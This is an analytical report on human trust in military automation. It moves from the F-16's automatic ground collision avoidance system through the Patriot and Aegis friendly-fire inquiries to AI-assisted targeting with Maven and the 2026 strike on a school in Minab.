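The participants probably saw errors far more often than a working pilot would. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM Environments* (2025), a set of slides from the same line of research, puts the error rate in previous experiments at about 30 per cent and describes it as unrealistically high. People can learn which kind of error to expect when they see one every few minutes, but they may never learn this if they see only one a year.

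### How researchers measure trust

Researchers use several measures of trust, and each can change for reasons that have nothing to do with trust.

| Measure | What researchers record | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Ratings before or after a task | A wish to give the expected answer, or to justify what one has just done |
| Switching | How often or how long the operator uses the automation | Workload, orders, or the effort of turning it on |
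| Gaze | How often the operator looks at the automation or the raw data | Boredom, confusion, or a scanning routine learned in training |
| Time to intervene | The delay between a fault and the operator's response | Distraction, or difficulty in spotting the fault |
| Heart rate and similar signals | Physical arousal | Stress or effort |

An operator can score high on one measure of trust and low on another without contradiction. Suppose a radar operator leaves the automatic labels on for her entire shift because her orders require it. She checks the raw radar return every ten seconds, takes over quickly when a label looks wrong, and rates her trust as high because the shift was uneventful. Her use of the labels and her questionnaire suggest high trust, but her gaze and reaction time suggest caution.

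Questionnaires can also combine different kinds of trust. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, measured the American public's trust in a system's reliability separately from interpersonal trust. A soldier might expect a drone to work nearly every time and still not trust it as she would a comrade. If she is asked only whether she trusts the drone, she has to decide which kind of trust to report.

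Studies also use the same terms for different behaviours. In the Army study, "compliance" meant accepting a prompt to turn automation on, and "reliance" meant how long it stayed on. In the collision experiment, "compliance" meant acting on an alarm, and "reliance" meant accepting the absence of one. A review that pooled "reliance" across the two studies would combine different behaviours.

Ranes and colleagues recommend developing measures of trust that capture behaviour instead of belief. An earlier review by members of the same laboratory also rated behavioural measures best for aircrew, and found that the suitable physiological measures mainly tracked arousal. Behavioural logs suit a designer who wants to know whether pilots will use a new aid. But an armed force that plans to prevent accidents by changing its pilots' attitudes also needs to measure those attitudes separately, and to count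 accidents before and after the change. Those counts are easier to get for a system that crews have flown with for years, such as the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance, than for a hypothetical weapon described in a questionnaire.

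## A fighter-jet safety system that pilots had to accept

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, briefly takes control of an F-16 when the jet is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force has used it since 2014, long enough to count the pilots it has saved. Pilots can switch it off, so a pilot who trusts it too little could die in a crash it would have prevented.

In *controlled flight into terrain*, a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it in time. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes two conditions that lead to it. One is spatial disorientation, in which the pilot loses track of how the aircraft is moving and may feel level while diving. The other is loss of consciousness in a hard turn, when acceleration drives blood from the head towards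 the legs.

Taiwan's F-16s do not yet have the ground-collision avoidance system. On 8 December 2025, one of their pilots passed out during a hard manoeuvre, and the jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. The pilot came round after repeated radio calls from a wingman, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026).

Older collision-avoidance systems mostly gave warnings and were prone to false alarms. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond with the wrong manoeuvre.

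### How the system recovers an aircraft

Auto-GCAS runs throughout the flight and needs no action from the pilot:

1. The computer uses the jet's position, speed and attitude to predict the path of an automatic recovery.
2. It compares the prediction with a digital map of the terrain.
3. It works out how much time is left before a recovery would come too late. As a collision approaches, two arrowheads, called chevrons, move in from the sides of the pilot's head-up display.
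4. When 1.5 seconds are left, the chevrons meet and the system takes control. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight.
5. Once the jet is clear of the ground, the system returns control to the pilot.

Earlier designers had defined a premature recovery by height above the ground. The Auto-GCAS team used time instead, and a simplified calculation shows why. A jet diving at angle γ with speed *v* loses this much height in a pull-up at *n* G:

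height lost = (*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ) / (*n* − 1)]

Here *g* is the acceleration of gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes constant speed and wings that are already level. At 450 knots, a 5-G recovery from a 30-degree dive takes about 180 metres. The jet falls about another 170 metres during the 1.5 seconds of margin, so the system would act at about 350 metres above flat ground. In a 60-degree dive it would have to act at about 940 metres. A trigger fixed at 350 metres would act far too late in the steep dive, and one fixed at 940 metres would interrupt many shallow dives that the pilot had under control.

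### Why preventing crashes came third

The designers ranked three principles. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, then avoid impeding the mission, and only then prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because a pilot who finds the system a nuisance may turn it off. Parasuraman and Riley traced this kind of disuse to false alarms.

In an invented example, one version of the system prevents 98 per cent of crashes, and pilots always leave it on. A second version acts earlier and would prevent 99.5 per cent if left on, but it interrupts so many attacks that pilots have it switched off in a fifth of the dangerous moments. It therefore prevents only about 80 per cent of crashes. Waiting is justified because acting early makes pilots less likely to keep the system on. Without that effect, acting early would be better, since an unnecessary pull-up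 usually does much less harm than a crash.

Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own limit of comfort, to find out how long the system should wait before acting. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The researchers used these flights to set a *nuisance budget*, the time between when a recovery stops feeling premature and the last moment when it would still clear the ground. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that the resulting design requirement was 1.5 seconds. Pilots told them that the system does not act sooner than they would themselves.

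Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and Defence Blog reports that they can also override it. The designers chose a recovery maneuver that pilots already knew from training, and test pilots said its familiarity helped them trust the system.

### What test pilots thought of it

Many pilots did not want the system at first. US Air Force slides in *Distrust of Automation* (2021), from ASASI, a society of air-safety investigators, describe "fierce resistance" among pilots to a technology that engineers had been developing since at least 1983. Koltai and colleagues found that some decision makers believed that good pilots don't crash and that such accidents weed out the weak.

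Koltai and colleagues, and Lyons and colleagues, reported on fifteen experimental test pilots who had worked with Auto-GCAS. They were fourteen men and one woman, aged 28 to 65, with a median of two and a half years' experience of the system. The pilots answered an online questionnaire and gave interviews, and the researchers watched test missions and attended pilots' conferences.

Avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust. They also trusted the system more after seeing it work, and most strongly trusted the engineers and managers behind it. They said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it. Rumours reduced trust, and the researchers heard one that Auto-GCAS had failed on a jet that crashed, although that jet didn't have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with something else.

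Eleven pilots marked on a graph how their trust had changed in relation to the system's capability. Most started with too little trust and moved close to the line where trust matched capability, ending slightly below it. Koltai and colleagues interpreted this as calibrated trust with some healthy scepticism. But the pilots compared their trust with the capability they perceived, so the graph can't show whether their trust matched the system's actual reliability. They also marked their initial trust from memory.

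Several pilots said Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves. Pilots who think this way may trust the technology and still switch it off because they overrate their own flying. In that case, better evidence of its reliability wouldn't change their minds.

Some pilots liked the chevrons because they could pull up before the system did. Others worried that pilots would use them to judge how low they could fly. Three of the fifteen said Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported flying lower more comfortably with it. This resembles behavioural adaptation, a concept that Christianson and colleagues borrowed from road-safety research. The programme's supporters may have encouraged it when they promoted Auto-GCAS as a combat improvement as well as a safety system, to win over pilots and the people who controlled the money.

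Bolder flying would have to become very common to cancel the safety system's benefit. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened before. At that rate, pilots would have to get into fifty times as many impending crashes for deaths to reach the number expected without the system. If the system stopped only 80 per cent of the new kinds of crash that bolder flying produced, five times as many impending crashes would cancel the benefit.

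Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who help develop a system may be biased in its favour, and that interviews can't establish causes. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) also relied on interviews, but with Air Force F-16 pilots rather than the system's own test pilots. The field study was already under way when the Air Force credited Auto-GCAS with its first save, over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

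News that the system has saved a pilot plausibly raises trust, just as the rumour of a failure lowered it. The effect is hard to isolate because pilots heard about the saves while they were getting used to the system. A researcher would have to question the same pilots before and after they heard of a save, and compare them with pilots who had flown as much but had not heard of one.

### Counting the saves

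In one of the early saves, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that Auto-GCAS detected the coming crash and rolled the jet upright. The pilot later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system, in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George. George, a pilot in the same test squadron, had died in 2001 with the photographer Judson Brohmer when their F-16 flew into the ground. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the squadron's commander said Auto-GCAS could have saved them, but their jet didn't have it.

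The latest count from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) is 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. In December 2026, the head of the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). She was announcing a contract to fit the system to Israeli F-16s.

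The two counts imply that the system saved ten aircraft in roughly the first six years and two in the next six. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop. Pilots may have had fewer close calls, or the later count may be incomplete. The manufacturer also has an interest in reporting a high number, although the count grew modestly.

Taiwan's losses show what can happen without the system. NOWnews describes an F-16 that hit a mountain in 2018 and two more crashes in 2020 and 2022 after pilots lost consciousness. A former Taiwanese F-16 pilot told NOWnews that Auto-GCAS might have prevented the later accidents. Taiwan's older jets have analogue flight controls, and FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that fitting the system requires rewiring and a special hybrid computer. Pilots' distrust had little to do with the delay in installing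 it.

Auto-GCAS might not have saved every pilot who crashed in a jet without it. On 6 January 2026 Taiwan lost another F-16 after the pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, reported a mission computer fault that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude. He radioed that he was ejecting. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the loss on the missing system, because Auto-GCAS takes data from the mission computer and can't work if that computer has failed.

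### What trust contributed

The evidence that the system saved a particular pilot is unusually good. If a pilot is unconscious in a dive and the jet recovers by itself, flight data can show where it would have hit the ground. If the pilot was awake, the save is less certain, because he might have pulled up in the last second and a half.

The evidence that trust produced these saves is much weaker. Each saved pilot had left Auto-GCAS on, but he may have done so because he trusted it, because his squadron expected him to, or because he never thought about it. The published counts don't include any measure of what the saved pilots thought of the system beforehand. In the simulator study by Ranes and colleagues, pilots' trust scores didn't predict how much they used automation, so it would be unwise to assume that trust explains its use here.

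Auto-GCAS also requires very little trust in daily use. It almost never interferes, so even a sceptical pilot has little reason to turn it off. The limit on nuisance activations may therefore have saved lives directly, by removing the usual reason pilots disable such systems, and their warmer attitude may have been a by-product.

Crashes of jets fitted with the system would be more informative than a longer list of saves, which leaves out crashes that happened with the system switched off. Investigators could record whether the system was on and, if not, whether the pilot had switched it off and why. If distrustful pilots switched it off more often than other pilots on equally dangerous flights, and then died in crashes it could have prevented, that would be good evidence that too little trust in the system causes deaths.

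Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35* reports that installation of Auto-GCAS on the F-35A began seven years ahead of plan, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. These decisions to extend the system to other aircraft show that the services and their suppliers have confidence in it, but they also leave open whether the pilots who will fly the jets do.

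### From terrain to targets

Armed forces that want operators to accept targeting software should be able to reuse some of the methods behind Auto-GCAS's success, such as involving users early and testing what they find intrusive. But targeting software will mostly lack the conditions that made Auto-GCAS easy to trust.

Auto-GCAS has to predict the path of one aircraft whose controls it can operate, and the physics of a recovery is well understood. Targeting software has to infer who somebody is or what they intend, often from incomplete data and sometimes against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Waiting until the last moment, as Auto-GCAS does, doesn't make that inference much easier. Any conscious pilot who is about to hit a mountain wants to pull up, but two competent officers can look at the same radar track with seconds left and disagree about whether to fire.

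Pilots also notice an unwanted pull-up immediately and can complain to the engineers after landing, while an analyst who approves a strike on the wrong house may never find out. The pilot's own life depends on Auto-GCAS, but the people in the house had no say in whether to rely on the targeting software.

The F-16's safety system pulls the jet away from the ground if the pilot takes no action in a dive. By contrast, Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* reports that in 2003 the Patriot system shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen, when its crews did not intervene.

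## Air-defence accidents and what their inquiries found

In 2003, Patriot air-defence systems fired at allied jets in two accidents. In the first, the crew decided to fire. In the second, an officer gave an order without realising that it would launch missiles. It is therefore only partly right to say that the crews sat by while an automatic weapon fired. Official inquiries reconstructed both accidents, along with two shootdowns by American cruisers, and recovered much of what the equipment displayed and what its operators did.

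### A Tornado that fitted the profile of a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. A US Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun to descend.
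2. The descent met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The screen showed the symbol for one, coming straight at the battery.
3. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did.
5. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both airmen.

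The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF had failed without its crew knowing. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the board suspected a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure could have disabled every mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had little information about the surrounding airspace.

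The board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. A less trusting crew might therefore have spared the jet, but mainly by hesitating, because the crew had already made the obvious check and received no reply, which was consistent with the computer's classification. The same hesitation could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

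American investigators found no negligence. They concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### An order to get ready

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators after the accidents.

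NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that on 2 April two batteries told their command centre they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Interference affecting both radars could produce the same error in each, so the second report may have added little evidence that the missile was real.

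The tactical director at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. As the Patriot interceptor approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched to its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor killed the pilot, 30-year-old Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

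The standby rule didn't cause the launch, since a battery with its launchers ready would have fired at the same false track sooner. But the rule added a second check only if the person ordering the launchers to "ready" remembered that this would let the battery fire.

Hawley's account of this accident has changed. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the 2017 version, the system had tracked something that wasn't there, and the jet was nearby. The difference affects the remedy. Better aircraft identification might have saved White if the computer had mistaken his jet for a missile. But if the track was false, an IFF challenge aimed at it would have received no reply, which could have seemed to confirm that the track was a threat.

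An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias.

### How far trust explains the Patriot accidents

Hawley argues that the Army trusted Patriot naively. The logic behind Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, where there are far more aircraft to confuse with targets. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army complacent. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

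In his 2007 report, Hawley describes a series of operational tests that had already shown Patriot's software misclassifying targets. Upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and operators' training never covered it. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that officers had become less skilled at keeping track of aircraft because of twelve years' focus on ballistic missiles.

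The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, similarly concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. The war instead involved nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. The board was also puzzled that nobody had fixed Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, after it performed badly in many exercises.

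This is good evidence of what the Army taught, but weaker evidence that the crews trusted the automation, because a soldier who has learned to fire quickly on a symbol may do so out of obedience. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, spoke of operators' "absolute trust in automation", but he was interpreting their behaviour after the accidents. Neither Hawley nor the boards report any measurement of trust from before they happened.

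Overtrust explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director accepted that a missile was coming but hadn't yet decided to fire, and he misunderstood what his order would do. A clear display of the batteries' mode might have corrected that misunderstanding, but a warning that Patriot makes mistakes would not have done so.

The commanders' response to the second accident was itself dangerous. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a procedure, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles had caused damage or deaths. Fortunately, Iraq fired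 no more missiles that the batteries needed to engage.

### What Aegis showed aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His team could compare the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which recorded each track and the buttons that operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his report and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed it.

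The first mistake came within minutes of take-off, when an operator checked the aircraft's IFF but left the equipment's range setting on the airport instead of moving it along with the airliner. He received a single reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He reported the aircraft as an F-14, and almost nobody questioned it.

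Captain William Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored his warnings, but he held off because it was not emitting radar signals. In the last minute, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire.

| | What the ship's equipment recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A continuous climb, to 13,500 feet at impact | A rapid descent in the final minute |
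| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760; one stray Mode II reading early on | The code of an Iranian military aircraft |
| Course | Inside the airway, 3 or 4 miles from its centre line | A turn out of the airway to attack |
| Aircraft type | Nothing, because Aegis could not determine it | An F-14 |

The Fogarty report supports the claim by Kahn and colleagues (2024) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as climbing, but not their claim that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgement. The aircraft's Mode III code was the one air traffic control had assigned to the flight, but military aircraft can transmit in Mode III too. Crowe wrote that the sensors had given "no clear piece of information that it was not an F-14". That is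 generous to the crew, since the climb and the code both fitted an airliner, though neither proved that it was one.

The captain and his air-defence adviser relied on their colleagues. The adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but didn't look. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them. The captain was watching the gunboats on large screens that couldn't show altitude in real time. More reliance on Aegis would have helped, but nothing in the testimony suggests that these officers ignored the altitude because they distrusted the system.

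Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer reported a descent, when his own display showed a climb, because of stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening disregards or misperceives evidence that doesn't fit. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history for the Navy, instead points to a change in track numbers. Flight 655 was first numbered 4474. The computer then matched it with a track from the frigate USS Sides, gave it the number Sides had been using, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, somebody correctly told him that it was descending at 450 knots.

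If Cox is right, the crew accepted accurate output about the wrong aircraft, partly because the software had reused a number. Neither overtrust nor undertrust describes this mistake well. Stress may still have contributed, because the petty officer kept repeating his warning and was reportedly yelling by the end.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, and he censured the air-defence adviser for passing it on unchecked. Crowe thought this report was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was close, heading for the ship and not answering. He recommended dropping the censure, and the defence secretary agreed.

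The clearest example of misplaced trust in Aegis that day was aboard the Sides, where Commander David Carlson had an ordinary frigate's radar. He saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and giving off no emissions typical of an F-14. When he pointed his missile radar at it to provoke a reaction, it did not respond, and he concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he didn't pass this on because he assumed that the more advanced cruiser had better information.

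### Two services and two jobs for the operator

Patriot and Aegis can do nearly the same things, so Kahn and colleagues focus their contrast on how each service defines the operator's job. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because operators have very little time to act against ballistic missiles. Operators therefore mainly monitor the computer and stop it when it is wrong. Navy sailors can identify a track by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and the 1991 training manual stated that their duties required "total commitment".

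Kahn and colleagues infer that an organisation can build in a bias towards the machine, as the Army did, or towards the human, as the Navy did, and that either bias can lead to disaster. They illustrate the first with the Patriot accidents and the second with the Vincennes.

The first half of this argument is fairly convincing, because the British and American inquiries both found that the Army had taught crews to trust the system. The second half has several problems. The Navy wrote the manual three years after the Vincennes fired, so it can't have influenced that crew and may reflect lessons from the disaster. The crew's errors came from misreading, or not reading, the system's data. And Carlson, a naval officer who had judged the aircraft correctly on his own, kept quiet because he thought Aegis would have better information.

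The comparison also rests on a few cases, which differ in many ways. Patriot crews were mainly defending against missiles, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle beside a busy air route. Each service might have made much the same mistakes using the other's manuals.

### The Gettysburg and a fault that nobody mentioned

The Gettysburg's attack on two F/A-18s in December 2024 began with an incomplete handover. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch changed in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were flying back to their carrier. The new operators didn't know that the IFF was malfunctioning, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown. The investigators found "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly.

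Confidence in the combat system played a part, in a narrow sense. An "unknown" label is much stronger evidence that a contact is hostile when the IFF works than when it doesn't. Suppose twenty friendly aircraft and one hostile missile are in range. If 95 per cent of friendly aircraft answer a working IFF, the screen will show about two unknowns, one of them hostile. If the IFF is down, it will show 21 unknowns. The chance that any one of them is hostile falls from about a half to less than 5 per cent. A watch officer who doesn't know about the fault will overestimate that chance, even if her reasoning is sound.

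She may not be especially trusting, either, since most people assume equipment works unless told otherwise. The final error, mistaking the first jet for a cruise missile, was also human.

The Navy mostly blamed the organisation. According to a statement quoted by Janes, the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group had trained together too little and lacked cohesion, and there was a "lack of forceful backup" on board. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up when a shipmate is about to make a mistake. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page investigation that found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Commanders saw what was happening too late for "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, to prevent the shootdown. Janes reported that both aviators survived, one with minor injuries according to the first assessment.

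### The four accidents compared

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988 | F/A-18, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System output | Wrong: labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile | Wrong: showed a ballistic missile that did not exist | Right about the climb; one IFF reading probably from another aircraft | Uninformative: "unknown", with the IFF faulty |
| What people did | Accepted it and fired | Accepted the track, then triggered an automatic launch by mistake | Accepted the stray IFF reading; overlooked the climb | Judged a friendly jet to be a cruise missile |
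| Time available | About one minute | Very short; the inquiry summaries give no figure | About four minutes from the captain's first warning, with less than one for the final decision | Minutes |
| Organisational factors | Training to trust the system, broad criteria, missing codes and communications | Standby rule combined with automatic mode | Gun battle, altitude missing from the large screens, inexperienced officer in a key post | Poor handover, little joint training, nobody objecting forcefully |
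| Harm | Two dead | One dead | 290 dead | One jet lost, no deaths |

The operators accepted wrong output in both Patriot cases. The naval cases are harder to classify as acceptance or rejection because the crews combined several pieces of information, some of them from other people. The Vincennes case, for example, could be coded either way, depending on whether the coding is based on the transponder or the altitude.

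### What inquiries leave uncounted

Recorded data give inquiries much better evidence than memory does. Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 had been diving outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing within the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Without the tapes, the official account might have repeated the crew's sincere but false recollections.

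The tapes couldn't show what would have happened without the altitude report. Crist and Crowe had the same evidence and disagreed about whether the report changed the captain's decision. Investigators also know which piece of information was correct, so it stands out far more than it did at the time. Nearly any accident looks preventable with that knowledge, and Navy officials stressed that the Gettysburg shootdown was preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

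Armed forces also investigate themselves. The first public version of the Fogarty report left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, according to Cox. US Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings on the death of a Navy pilot whom a Patriot missile killed in 2003, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

A larger problem is that inquiries begin with a failure. Hawley calculates that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units were fratricides, a rate of 18 per cent. Measured against 41,000 flights, the same two shootdowns are a rate of one in 20,500. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units in the war could have seen every flight, crews had nearly 2.5 million occasions to mistake a friend for an enemy, and did so less than once per million occasions. The rates differ because they are based on engagements, flights and opportunities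 for error respectively, and people with different interests would probably cite different ones.

None of the three measured overtrust. Measuring it would require knowing how often Patriot displayed a false missile and how often its crews held fire. If crews rejected 50 of 52 false missiles, they were checking well and had two fatal lapses, but if they rejected one of three, they were hardly checking. The published inquiries don't give these figures.

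They also can't show that training crews to trust the system made the difference, because the crews that destroyed nine real missiles presumably had much the same training. Comparing the engagements by type of target is a little more informative. All nine successes were against ballistic missiles, and the only target an American crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A crew that trusted the system because of its record against ballistic missiles would have had very little evidence of its reliability against anti-radiation missiles.

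Trials could supply some of the missing counts. Hawley says that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in trials of Patriot's software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. The organisers of a trial know what every track really is, so they can ask the crew beforehand how much it trusts the system, then record each false label and whether the crew rejects it.

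## AI-assisted targeting and civilian harm

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. Officials have partly blamed staff who relied too much on a targeting system called Maven. People who plan air strikes on buildings often have days or weeks, and they can usually set a doubtful target aside and review it later. They should therefore be better placed to catch a computer's mistakes than air-defence crews, who have to decide fast because a missile may be on its way.

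### From raw data to a commander's approval

*Project Maven* is a Pentagon programme that trains algorithms to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video and satellite images (computer vision). The name Maven can also refer to the *Maven Smart System*, software made by the American company Palantir that puts data from many sources on one screen and helps staff turn them into a list of targets. Google worked on Project Maven until 2018, when it left after protests and Palantir took its place (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

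Bloomberg News described how the system fits into American targeting in an investigation that ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Maven sits between the first intelligence and the final reviews. In simplified form, people can catch an error at several points:

1. Sensors supply images and signals, and databases supply what analysts have recorded about each site. Maven draws on more than 150 inputs. An analyst can compare a site's record with a recent photograph.
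2. Algorithms mark objects in the images. An imagery specialist can look at the same image and disagree.
3. Staff use Maven to put together a list of proposed targets and match them to the aims of the operation. This used to take hours, but before the attack on Iran much of it took several minutes. Staff can ask how old the evidence for each site is.
4. Targeteers, lawyers and sometimes specialists in civilian harm review the proposals. The specialists map the civilian surroundings and look for less dangerous ways to strike.
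5. A commander approves or rejects each target.
6. A crew launches the weapon. If it is a cruise missile, the crew probably can't see who is in the building.

Having several reviewers gives less protection when they all rely on the same evidence. If three reviewers each miss one error in five and work from separate evidence, all three will miss about one error in 125. If all three read the same outdated record, they may well make the same mistake, so their agreement adds almost no assurance that they are right.

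People can also misinterpret what the software correctly detects. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, links this detection to an attack that killed two farm labourers on their way home and blew off the right arm of a third, named Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. If Shabibi's account is correct, the algorithm was right that there was a vehicle, but someone still had to judge who was inside it while helicopters were already in the air.

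Armed forces value Project Maven mainly for its speed. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, quotes Vice Admiral Whitworth, who headed the agency that adopted Maven. He claimed that a 20-person targeting team using it had outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people had to check 1,000 proposals in an hour, each proposal would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

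### How a school became a target

The school in Minab stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. In images from December 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting.

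An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. Bloomberg reported on the remark in June in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the remark never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

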